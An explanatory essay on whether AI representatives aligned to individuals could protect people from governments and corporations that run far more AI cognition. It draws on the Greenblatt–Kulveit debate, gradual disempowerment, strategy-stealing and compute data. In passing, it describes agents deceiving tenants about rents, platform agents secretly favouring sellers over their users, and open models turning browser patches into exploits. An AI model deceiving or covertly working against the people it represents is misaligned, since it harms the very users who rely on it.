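# Whether aligned AI representatives of individuals can protect people from governments and corporations that run far more cognition

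## What an AI representative is and what it would have to protect

An AI representative is an AI agent that advises one person and negotiates or acts for that person. Several researchers have proposed that everyone should have one, to protect ordinary people in a world where AI does most of the work and makes many of the decisions. But governments and corporations will also run AI systems, and they can afford far more of them. It is an open question whether personal representatives would still protect people under those conditions. Two AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Jan Kulveit, gave the question its present form in an exchange in mid-2025.

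### A lease and a benefit claim

Some landlords already use AI to deal with their tenants. Brian Pace rents one of more than 4,000 units at Park La Brea, an apartment complex in Los Angeles where maintenance requests go first to a chatbot named Liv. Pace once texted Liv a picture of a flooded hallway, and a crew arrived an hour later. But when water poured through his own ceiling, Liv offered over the phone to transfer him to maintenance and then hung up. He eventually reached a human, but he told Bisaha (2026, *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*) that he now feels easier to ignore.

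Pace has no agent of his own, but suppose a tenant like him did and the lease were up for renewal. (The figures here are invented.) A comparable flat nearby rents for $2,300 a month, and moving would cost $3,000. Over a twelve-month lease, the tenant would pay an average of $2,550 a month by moving, so staying is better at any rent below that. If the tenant leaves, the landlord loses one month's rent, spends $1,500 on cleaning and advertising, and re-lets the flat at $2,400, for an average of $2,075 a month over the year. Any rent between $2,075 and $2,550 therefore leaves both sides better off than if the tenant moved.

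A party's outside option is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. Here the outside options set the two ends of the range. Leverage is what a party can withhold or impose that the other side cares about. The tenant can withhold a year's rent or call the housing inspector, and the landlord can withhold the home. A good representative would work out both limits and argue for a rent near the bottom of the range. The landlord's system would argue for the top, and deception would give it more room. A tenant who comes to believe that comparable flats cost $2,600 will accept anything up to $2,850, even though the market hasn't changed.

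A party's cognition is how much thinking it can do, which depends on how capable its models are, how long they run, and how many copies run at once. The landlord might run a strong model for hours over thousands of past renewals while the tenant's cheaper model runs for a minute. This difference is the cognition gap. The landlord also has advantages that don't come from the gap. Even if both sides ran identical models, the landlord would still hold the records of every other tenancy in the building, and the tenant would probably still need a home more than the landlord needs this tenant.

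Suppose the same tenant loses work and claims a benefit. No other agency offers it, so the only alternative is to go without, and the tenant can't haggle over the amount because officials apply rules. The nearest real case is in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for closer review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, staff still make every decision on the selected cases, but the department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential because it says disclosure would weaken its defence against fraud. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, found that only 21 per cent of reviews turn up a payment error. It also found that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled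 people and non-UK claimants. A claimant's representative could gather the payslips and draft a reply in seconds, but it would have a much harder time arguing against a criterion that nobody outside the department can see.

### Whose agent it is

An agent's principal is the person, firm or government it acts for. Here, an agent is aligned when it is trying to do what its principal wants. Alignment is separate from capability, so an aligned agent can still be slow, badly informed or outclassed.

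It can be hard to tell who an AI representative's principal is. Brightplace, a New York startup, offers renters an AI adviser that calculates a flat's monthly cost, including fees and move-in charges. Landlords can also deploy the adviser on their own websites, according to Commercial Observer's *Brightplace Launches AI Rental Advisor* (2026). A renter who asks it there whether to look elsewhere is asking software that the landlord installed. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which a platform instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. Such an agent works for the company that deployed it and only partly for the shopper. The law forbids human agents to profit secretly from such an arrangement, but apparently does not yet apply the same rule to AI agents.

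*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents loyal to platform companies from agents that act solely in their users' interests. Only the second kind counts as an AI representative, and few people have one so far. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a paper from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that most consumer AI still works as a tool that supports a decision and leaves the monitoring and the action to the user.

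Greenblatt and Kulveit both assume in their argument that each person has a representative that really is aligned to that person. Whether anyone can build one is a hard problem in its own right. But without this assumption, one could blame any bad outcome on a disloyal agent, which would hide the effect of the cognition gap.

### Why people might need one

The larger worry behind the proposal is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people fairly well partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because institutions could not run without people. Firms needed workers, who then had wages to spend (pay for labour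 has stayed at around 60 per cent of US output for over a century). States needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they had reasons to educate people and extend political rights to them. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that does not. People also cannot count on one institution to hold another in check, because a company that grows rich on AI can spend the money on lobbying the state.

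Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. They list many partial remedies, including AI delegates, or representatives, that would advocate for people's interests "with high fidelity" and keep up with the competition better than people can. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the thesis itself, pointing out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress.

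### Kulveit's three questions

Greenblatt put much more weight on representatives. His post of 31 May 2025, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, ranks possible remedies for a future in which most people's labour has lost its value. The "intelligence curse" is much the same worry as gradual disempowerment, with more stress on economic incentives. He wrote the post in about an hour and a half and presented it as quick guesses. One of his top three proposals is to align AI representatives to individual humans. They would advise people on how to advance their interests and, under each person's direction, would also act on those interests themselves. They would invest a person's savings as competitively as anyone else's. They would warn when shareholders were losing control of a company, or voters were losing control of a democracy, and would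 point out when someone seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards. Greenblatt expected most of the problem to go away if everyone had an aligned and competitive representative early enough.

Kulveit, who works at Charles University in Prague and is the first author of the disempowerment paper, replied in the comments with three questions:

1. Do states and corporations also have aligned representatives?
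2. Is the cognitive power of all these representatives equal, roughly equal or wildly unequal?
3. If it is unequal, "why are the resulting equilibria pro-human?"

For example, if GPT-4 represented him while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of o4, a much stronger model, he would expect the government to talk his representative into whatever it wanted.

In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own conduct. Suppose every landlord in a city negotiates through a powerful AI system and every tenant through a weak one. A landlord who gave up their system would earn less, and a tenant who gave up theirs would pay more. The arrangement is therefore stable, whether or not tenants can afford to live there. In a pro-human outcome, ordinary people keep a secure livelihood, their rights and a real say in decisions that affect them. Answering Kulveit's third question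 requires a reason to think that an equilibrium between unequal agents would also be pro-human.

The first question is largely settled, since a landlord uses Liv and a ministry uses the benefit model, although both are well short of the strategic agents Kulveit had in mind. The second question bears on Greenblatt's proposal because he asked for representatives that are *competitive* as well as aligned, and Kulveit doubts that people would get them. Greenblatt wrote in the same thread that he did not plan to engage with the comments, for lack of time. On 4 June Kulveit expanded his objection into a post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025). He assumes that everyone starts with a personally aligned representative and still expects individuals to lose ground, though he allows that representatives would help at the margin.

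### Protection from a firm and protection from a government

Protecting a person from a firm means securing fair terms, preventing deception and keeping the person free to leave. Consumer law already covers much of this for AI. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says British businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built it. The agent must not mislead customers, including by omission, and must respect their cancellation rights. The business must disclose that the agent is an AI wherever that might affect a customer's decision. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. A representative that catches a seller's agent making a false claim about prices would therefore have somewhere to take the complaint.

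Being free to leave helps a tenant only if there is somewhere better to go. In November 2025 the US Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The government had alleged that the software drew on private data from competing landlords and included features that limited rent decreases. Critics called this "algorithmic collusion" (Rico, 2025). Under the proposed terms, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, train its models only on data at least twelve months old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. For the tenant in the earlier example, such coordination would raise the rent on the $2,300 flat down the road, making the outside option worse before the negotiation begins. A representative arguing over one lease cannot undo that, however clever it is, and in the RealPage case the remedy came from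 a government.

That is one reason protection from governments is the more basic problem. A government writes the rules under which both the firm and the tenant bargain, and it employs the people who enforce them. A tenant can change landlords for $3,000, but changing countries costs far more, and many people cannot do it at all. A person's protections against a government are rights that officials cannot waive, due process (reasons for a decision, and a hearing before someone independent), and a vote that counts. In the benefit case, due process is the protection that is weakened, because a claimant cannot easily contest a selection whose grounds are secret.

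The vote could also lose its force less visibly. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue as before, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. They also note that human soldiers and police can refuse an order, a check that disappears once machines replace them. Even accurate advice from a representative about which candidate would serve its principal best would help little if the winner no longer decides very much.

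### Three standards of success

People who disagree about whether representatives "work" often use different standards. The least demanding standard is that the person gets a better deal than they would without a representative. Suppose the landlord's AI could push an unaided tenant to a rent of $2,540 a month, and her representative brings it down to $2,450. The representative has succeeded by this standard, because the tenant did better than she would have alone against the landlord's AI. But if she would have settled at $2,300 with a human letting agent a few years earlier, she is still $150 a month worse off than she would have been then.

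A second standard is that people keep a share proportional to their resources. Someone who owns a millionth of a country's wealth today should still have about a millionth of it, and of the influence that goes with it, after AI has transformed the economy. This is demanding because a small owner's representative must do as well per dollar as a large owner's. It also does not protect anyone who starts with nothing, and most people's main resource is their labour, which is expected to lose its value.

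The most demanding standard for a person without property is a secure minimum that does not depend on what they own. It includes enough to live on, enforceable rights and some real political say. An income that a ministry or a company can stop at will is not secure, however generous it is.

A society can meet one of the last two standards and fail the other. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than now, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Such a world fails the proportional standard but might provide the minimum, at least for a time. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. An economy could also honour every existing property claim in full and still leave people without property struggling to meet basic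 needs.

Kulveit concedes that representatives meet the first standard when he says they help at the margin. Greenblatt's hope that people could invest as well as anyone else mainly concerns the second. It is less clear whether either of them has an answer for a tenant with no savings and no job.

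## The case that aligned representatives would be enough

Greenblatt's post and the ideas behind it contain much of an answer to Kulveit's three questions, though he did not answer them himself. He does not expect representatives to make everyone equal. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* he doubts that the loss of labour's value would kill huge numbers of people or leave every human powerless, though he finds it quite plausible that a smaller group would end up with much of the power. He is counting on good representatives to help ordinary people use the power they still have now.

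### What the representative would do

A representative has to be competitive to preserve a person's share of a growing economy. Suppose a saver has $50,000 in a country where AI makes the economy ten times larger over ten years, or about 26 per cent growth a year. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.) If her representative invests as well as everyone else's, she ends up with $500,000 and the same share of the country's wealth as before. If her returns fall short by five percentage points a year, she ends up with about $333,000. She is much richer than she was, but she has lost a third of her share.

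The representative also has to watch over whatever gives her a claim on that wealth. A share in a company is worth something only while shareholders can make the managers pay them, and a vote matters only while elected politicians govern. Her representative might, for example, read the filings of every company she owns shares in and warn her that a proposed change to the voting rules would leave the managers answerable to nobody. She could then vote against it or sell.

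These warnings have to come while people still have something to negotiate with. Greenblatt says it is unclear whether good AI advisers could arrive before much of the disempowerment had already happened. He would have AI companies release new models more often, so that the public's representatives do not fall far behind the systems the companies use internally. He would also require the companies to let outsiders retrain their models for individual users.

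One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that there is no good time for representatives to arrive. While AI is still weak, results depend on the skill and attention of the person using it, and a tired worker will lose to a corporation's full-time lawyers. By the time AI is strong enough for the user's skill not to matter, most people will already have lost their power. Another commenter replied that powerful people want different laws and need allies, so some of them would have reason to defend a scheme like Greenblatt's. The first commenter's dilemma seems most serious for political fights, which take up a person's time, and less serious for investing, which is easier to hand over completely.

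### Copying whatever works

Greenblatt says that people with such representatives could "strategy steal effectively". The term comes from game theory. In a game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a spare move and then use that strategy. Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition between humans and unaligned AI systems in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence whose holders can decide later how to use it.

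Suppose a hundred groups each hold one per cent of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI controls one of them. If the other 99 can copy whatever that AI does, it cannot pull ahead, and each group should expect to keep about one per cent. The same reasoning applies if every AI is aligned to somebody. If a property company's AI finds a better way to invest, a tenant's AI can invest that way too.

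Christiano meant this as a premise that people could use in other arguments, and he did not claim to have shown that it is true. He and Wei Dai, who questioned him at length in the comments, discussed several ways in which it could fail:

1. The AI might not be aligned with the people it works for. This is the most obvious failure, and the question here sets it aside.
2. People may care less about the long run than their rivals do, and so spend what they could have invested. Christiano thinks this would cost them a one-time loss of influence without changing the basic dynamics. Dai replied that the one-time loss could still be large. It would happen even if everyone had equally good AI.
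3. People may hand their resources to an AI that they should not have trusted, because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Christiano said that this probably belonged in his original post. A cognition gap makes it more likely, since a stronger system can make a bad arrangement look attractive both to a person and to the person's representative.
4. A representative that respects its principal's wishes will also respect some of the principal's mistakes. Dai argued that it would then do worse than an AI that pursued the principal's real interests directly. A gap is not needed for this either, but a cleverer opponent can exploit the mistakes more thoroughly.
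5. People may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. A cognition gap leads to this failure directly.

Christiano replies to the last two points that the owner does not have to understand the strategy. Instead of telling her AI to start a car company, she can tell it to make her money and "make sure that I remain in control of that company and its profits", and the AI works out the rest. But this depends on a very capable AI. In Christiano's scheme, the owner's AI has learned from an even smarter one, which has all the knowledge that the unaligned systems have about which resources are worth having. A tenant whose cheap model faces thousands of copies of a much better one has no such help. Her representative may not find the winning strategy, or may find it after the opportunity has gone.

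The assumption also compares groups of similar size, but a property company is much larger than a tenant. A good investment strategy costs about the same to develop whether it will guide $50,000 or $50 billion, so the company can afford to put far more thought into each decision. Small savers would have to pool their money to match it.

For ordinary investing, though, a saver may not need to match it. Anyone today can buy an index fund, which holds a slice of every large listed company, and earn roughly the market's return without out-thinking professionals. A modest representative could do the same in an AI economy. For savings, this is probably the best reply to Kulveit's third question, because it explains why a weaker mind need not fall behind. It depends on the most valuable companies selling shares to the public and treating small shareholders like large ones. If the gains go to private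 firms, or if insiders issue themselves new shares, the saver falls behind anyway.

### People who start with little

Even if copying works perfectly, it only preserves shares. A representative that matches everyone else's returns will turn nothing into nothing.

People with small savings may do worse than that, because they have to live on them. Suppose the saver with $50,000 loses her wages and spends $20,000 a year. Even if she earns 26 per cent a year and prices stay the same, her money runs out in the fifth year. Someone who starts with a million dollars and has the same strategy, return and spending gets richer every year. Neither representative has made a mistake. Greenblatt thinks wealth redistribution and keeping democracy are good causes, but probably less useful to work on now. For this saver they would matter more than anything her representative could do with her portfolio.

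*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, proposes "alignment to the user", in which developers fit an AI closely to one person instead of to a company's policy or to human values in general. This could give people an income. Each agent would do paid work using its user's judgement, taste and practical knowledge, and the user would receive the earnings and pay tax on them. In the comments on Greenblatt's post, Laine says he expects that fitting an AI to one person will require training the model further for each user, because written instructions would not be enough.

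Greenblatt told Drago that he was not claiming his own proposal was any different. But he disagrees with Drago and Laine about why a personal agent would be valuable. Drago and Laine hope that individuals' knowledge will stay useful to the economy, at least for some years, and that people can use those years to acquire a stake in AI businesses. Greenblatt doubts that local data matter much. He is also sceptical of projects to keep teams of humans and AIs competitive, since firms already have huge incentives to work on that. If he is right, an agent fitted to a person without savings may earn no more than a generic one, and nobody has much reason to pay its user. Drago and Laine do not expect human augmentation to work for ever, and they also want stronger democratic institutions.

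### Bargaining over harm

People also have legal rights, which can be worth something even to a person who owns nothing else. Seb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, thinks AI agents could make those rights much easier to use. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), written in a personal capacity, builds on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase.

Suppose a factory's smoke does $500 of harm a year to each of 100 households, or $50,000 in total, and a filter would cost the factory $30,000 a year. If the households have a right to clean air, the factory will install the filter, because it would otherwise have to pay them at least $50,000 to accept the smoke. If the factory has a right to pollute, the households can pay it to install the filter, and any price between $30,000 and $50,000 leaves both sides better off. The factory installs the filter under either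 rule, and no regulator has to find out what the smoke or the filter costs.

Deals like this often fail because bargaining is expensive. If each of the 100 households spends $250 on finding the others, agreeing on terms and hiring a lawyer, these transaction costs, as economists call them, total $25,000. The deal is worth only $20,000 to the two sides together, so nobody makes it and the smoke continues. If an AI agent can do the same work for a dollar per household, the total falls to $100 and the deal goes through.

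Krier imagines this happening constantly and at a very small scale. An agent that knows its principal's child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the residents' agents drop the price to zero. Governments currently handle most such conflicts with bans and blanket rules, partly because asking everyone affected would take too long. In a programme thesis, ARIA, a British government research agency, similarly describes AI agents as "our faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify on people's behalf.

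Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make the economic case more cautiously. They expect agents to be adopted first in markets where people already hire human agents or rely on large platforms, such as housing and job search. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who deal in homes every day. An AI agent could draw on millions of past transactions, which they argue would give every user "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". As early evidence that AI can help people in markets, they cite a study which found that algorithmic help with job application essays raised hiring rates significantly.

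But they warn that even if everyone has good reason to adopt an agent, the overall result could be poor, particularly where agents are imperfectly aligned or one side knows more than the other. They say the net effect on welfare remains an empirical question, and they leave superintelligent AI out of their analysis. They also point out that some principals are harder to represent than others. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting, noise and much else, so a buyer's agent has more to get wrong. Tenants are probably harder to represent than landlords for the same reason.

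### Efficient deals and fair ones

Coase's argument implies that the factory will install the filter, but not how the two sides will split the $20,000 that the deal is worth. If the factory has the right to pollute and the two sides agree on $31,000, each household pays $310 for clean air that it values at $500. If the factory's agent can work out what each household is willing to pay, it can hold out for $499 from each, leaving each household with a gain of one dollar. Both outcomes are efficient in the economist's sense, so a cognition gap could shift nearly all the gains to the stronger side without making bargaining less efficient.

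The starting rule matters even more. When the households own the right to clean air, they pay nothing. If they are poor, the rule can also determine whether the filter is installed at all. Households that can afford only $200 each will raise $20,000, too little to pay for the filter, even though they might have refused $500 each to give up clean air if they had owned the right to it.

Krier accepts this. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash now. He calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice, and would start with the rights courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics. He would also settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving each person an equal vote regardless of wealth. He suggests public funding for basic agents as well. His case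 therefore relies on a government that defines rights sensibly and enforces them.

Krier expects the gap between rich and poor people's agents to be small. He argues that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies, and that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The falling price of AI does support him on simple tasks, where extra thinking soon stops helping. But negotiating agents, unlike phones, compete with one another. One reader, replying on the Cosmos Institute site, which published the essay, made the related objection that agents could differ in intelligence far more than people do. The reader argued that someone with a stronger agent might cheat the payment system, and that a world with contracts for everything could still favour the rich. Another reader doubted that suppliers would bother to bargain with each customer, because they often have better uses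 for the computing power. If a landlord sets a fixed rent, for example, a tenant's agent can't negotiate a lower one, however good it is.

Governments are a harder case, as Krier also says. A factory and its neighbours can rely on a contract because a court will enforce it. No outside court can enforce a contract against the state, so rulers can break their promises. The economist Daron Acemoglu has called this the problem of a "political Coase theorem". Krier hopes that public records of prices would make expropriation more embarrassing and that automated audits would expose corruption. These measures would help where voters or judges can still punish the abuses they reveal.

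### Why powerful people would keep control

Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition could eventually cause all humans to lose control, including those at the top. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, argues that this is unlikely if AI is aligned. Perhaps dozens of people control the few countries and companies that lead in AI. They want to keep their power, and they could ask a truthful superintelligent assistant whether their current plans would make them lose it. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and each would have a reason to honor it because they would deal with one another repeatedly.

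Competition pushes firms to let AI make decisions, but it pushes them much less to let AI own anything. An owner can leave the whole business to an AI, never check its work, and still collect the profits. The notes therefore predict that income will keep flowing to human owners even after wages disappear. They estimate that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess made after a couple of days of reading and thinking, but the reasoning is fairly strong when applied to people who already have power.

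The case is much weaker for people without wealth or office. A large shareholder can vote out a board and a minister can refuse to sign an order, so their representatives have powers to draw on as soon as they spot a threat. A person with no savings and no office has a vote, and otherwise depends on what the shareholder and the minister choose to do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that only a small fraction of people will own significant capital, and describes a strong pull towards concentrated economic power.

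One proposed remedy is for governments to tax AI systems' income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Another is for everyone to have an AI that represents their political interests. Both would help, but both need a state that still responds to voters, and officials determined to keep their power may not want to share it. The people in charge might still pay for everyone's food and housing, since this would cost them little in a much richer economy. But that support would not be secure without an enforceable right to it.

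## The case that the side with more cognition wins

If tenants can have AI representatives, so can landlords, banks and ministries. Kulveit's post of 4 June 2025 begins with this point. For illustration, he supposes that humans hold 60 per cent of the world's agency (its capacity to pursue goals) and corporations and states 20 per cent each. He argues that humans' share would grow if only individuals got aligned AI, but that it would be strange for them to have it while the AI companies and the US government had none. He therefore expects all three groups to have representatives. Every citizen might get a basic representative, but anyone who paid for more computing would get a far stronger one.

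A large company can already afford better lawyers than the people who sue it, but Kulveit thinks AI makes this imbalance worse because of how companies think.

### From brains to data centres

People and corporations both think with human brains today. A corporation has many more of them, but they combine badly because employees lose information when they pass it on and decisions have to wait for a few people. On many questions, a company can think no better than the best person it has working on them, so an outsider can sometimes out-think it.

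For example, a tenant who disputes a $400 cleaning charge may be dealing with a single employee, even if the landlord owns 4,000 flats. The employee has a dozen other disputes to settle that day and doesn't know what a colleague promised the tenant in March. If the tenant kept the emails, they have a good chance of winning.

A landlord that thinks with AI loses these handicaps. Every copy of its model can read every email, and the landlord can buy a better model or let the model think for longer. Kulveit also argues that corporations gain more from this change than people do, and he would bet that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". His reason is that a brain is already good at running the person it belongs to but was never well suited to running a corporation.

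Kulveit imagines a dispute between "my o5-mini-cheap" and "corporate o8-maxed-inference", invented names for future OpenAI models. The company's model is three generations newer and gets as much time to think as it can use. Kulveit expects his own representative to lose.

The tenant's representative is also an AI, so neither side is bound by human limits. But money may buy a larger advantage than it does with human lawyers. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour is not ten times as clever as one who charges $100, because both are human. If AI has no similar limit, a landlord with ten times the budget could keep buying better arguments, but the tenant's cheap model would do nearly as well if extra thinking soon stops helping. The substrate argument therefore depends on how quickly the returns to extra thinking fall, which probably varies by task.

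Kulveit concedes that the outcome is unclear. He would like a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the equilibria that people can reach. His research group, ACS, tried to study the question by having various AI systems bargain with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

Kulveit still favours building representatives, because he thinks people would be worse off if only states and corporations had good ones. Many people in a dispute with a company now have no lawyer, so even a modest representative could improve their position while the cognition gap grew. He also expects corporate AI systems to coordinate more easily than individuals' representatives, and he thinks people will need a state that is on their side.

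The same gap could open between individuals. One commenter on Kulveit's post noted that wealthy people could afford smarter, faster and more numerous AI systems, and that less cautious people would let theirs act with less supervision. The commenter expected people who started out powerful and acted recklessly to pull ahead. Another argued that the rich would pull ahead even if everyone's AI were equally intelligent, because some profitable strategies require a lot of starting capital.

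### Availability, quality and quantity

Kulveit's objection matters much less if the gap is small. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the gap down into differences in people's access to AI agents, in the quality of those agents and in their number. It defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that can result.

Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. A person may live where no company offers one, or may lack the money, language or skills to use one. Besides a good model, an agent needs software that lets it plan and act, and only a few providers have good versions. The paper also warns that governments could allow companies to export only weakened agents, so how good a representative someone can get might depend on their country.

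Quality covers a model's intelligence, speed and reliability, the outside tools it can use, and its disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality. A tenant's agent might reason as well as the landlord's but do worse because it cannot open the database that shows what the neighbours pay.

Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. A landlord with fifty agents can have each try a different approach to the same problem. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones.

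"Agentic Inequality" argues that unequal access to AI agents differs in kind from earlier digital divides. Someone who directs many agents has something closer to a workforce than to a better tool. Agents also compete directly with each other, so a tenant with a weak agent may pay more rent because the landlord has a strong one.

### What the largest companies have

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from companies like these. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch estimates that OpenAI used between 10 and 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch describes these estimates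 as tentative.

Epoch's central estimate is that about 16 million H100s are in operation worldwide. Divided equally among eight billion people, that would be one chip for every 500 people, or a little under three minutes of one chip per person per day.

But these figures exaggerate the gap most people would face, because a company that owns chips does not use all of them itself. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. A tenant's representative might well run in the same data centre as the landlord's, and the landlord's advantage would be that it could pay for more computing time. Someone in a dispute with Google itself is in a weaker position, because Google owns the computers their representative may need.

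The price of an hour on an AI chip also rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which names heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. The two companies' combined share of world compute was probably 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. In what Epoch calls a naive illustration, if they started from 20 per cent and their compute grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would use about 80 per cent within five years.

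Governments fit this argument less clearly. They share the remaining 29 per cent of AI compute with all other owners in the world, so many may have less AI cognition than Google. They can rent more, but a ministry's power over a benefit claimant comes mostly from the law and from its own records, both of which it would have without AI.

The best public evidence on the quantity of cognition comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A subscriber running one agent day and night would need about 82 years to match one day of that activity. These agents were not negotiating with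 anybody, but the figure indicates how many agents one company can already run at once.

Paying more can close only part of this difference. Sharp and colleagues expect premium subscriptions to offer better planning, more reliable work and more tools. They also warn that large groups of agents could be too expensive for individuals and small organisations to run.

Companies also keep some systems or features from the public. Epoch AI's database of models lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that check requests for dangerous content, but the related Claude Mythos 5 does not. Such filters exist for good reasons, and a tenant negotiating a lease would rarely notice them. They could matter more to someone whose representative has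 to defend her accounts against an attacker with an unfiltered model.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead the companies' internal systems are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster, which may be a sound reason for removing it.

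### What everyone else can get

The figures on what the public can use are much more encouraging for Greenblatt's side. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run the models. From January to May 2026, the best of these open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. Human expertise has never spread this way, since a tenant who waits a few months still can't get a lawyer as good as her landlord's.

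Models that run on ordinary computers also catch up fairly quickly. Epoch's page *Open-weight models* records an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. If that continues, someone with a good home computer could have a private representative about as capable as last year's best system.

The price of a given level of ability has also fallen. Epoch found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. If checking a lease takes only a certain level of skill, and a model reaches that level at a price only companies can afford, most tenants may be able to afford that skill before long. This can happen even while chip rental becomes more expensive, because newer models may do the same work with less computing.

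The newest models do not necessarily get cheaper, though. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. Falling prices help a tenant who needs a fixed skill, but if she needs to match whatever her landlord bought this month, she has to pay the current price.

Some dangerous capabilities also reach the public, with a longer delay. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. That month its researchers showed that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Companies that withhold such abilities may therefore keep them exclusive for only a few months. But once the abilities spread, anyone with $1,000 can use them against a person as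 well as on her behalf.

Quantity may matter less than you would expect from the number 30,000. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that the work of very similar agents overlaps more as agents are added, so the benefit of adding more can fall sharply. Several limited agents can even outperform one advanced agent if they use different models, instructions or tools. The landlord's thousandth copy of a model may add almost nothing, and a tenant might do better with three cheap models from different companies than with thirty copies of one of them.

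Even with the weights, a person still needs computing power and engineering to run a working representative, and companies have more of both. Most people would probably use a model that another company runs for them, which is easier but lets the provider change the model or raise its price.

### Why a few months can matter

How much a four-month lag matters depends on how fast the best models are improving, because the gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the rate of progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At that pace, a four-month lag leaves someone nearly twice as far behind in capability as it used to.

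The gap between open and closed models is clearer when individual models are compared. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher at its release five months earlier. Three days after Kimi came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2. On average the open models were 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch's margins of error for Kimi and GPT-5.5 overlap. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found a similar pattern using a different index. In June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching what a closed model had scored 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had 60 by June.

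Some skills improve even faster. One of Epoch's tests uses photographs to measure how well models reason about assembling IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, while open models trailed by about seven months. If the rise was steady, that lag amounted to about 36 percentage points.

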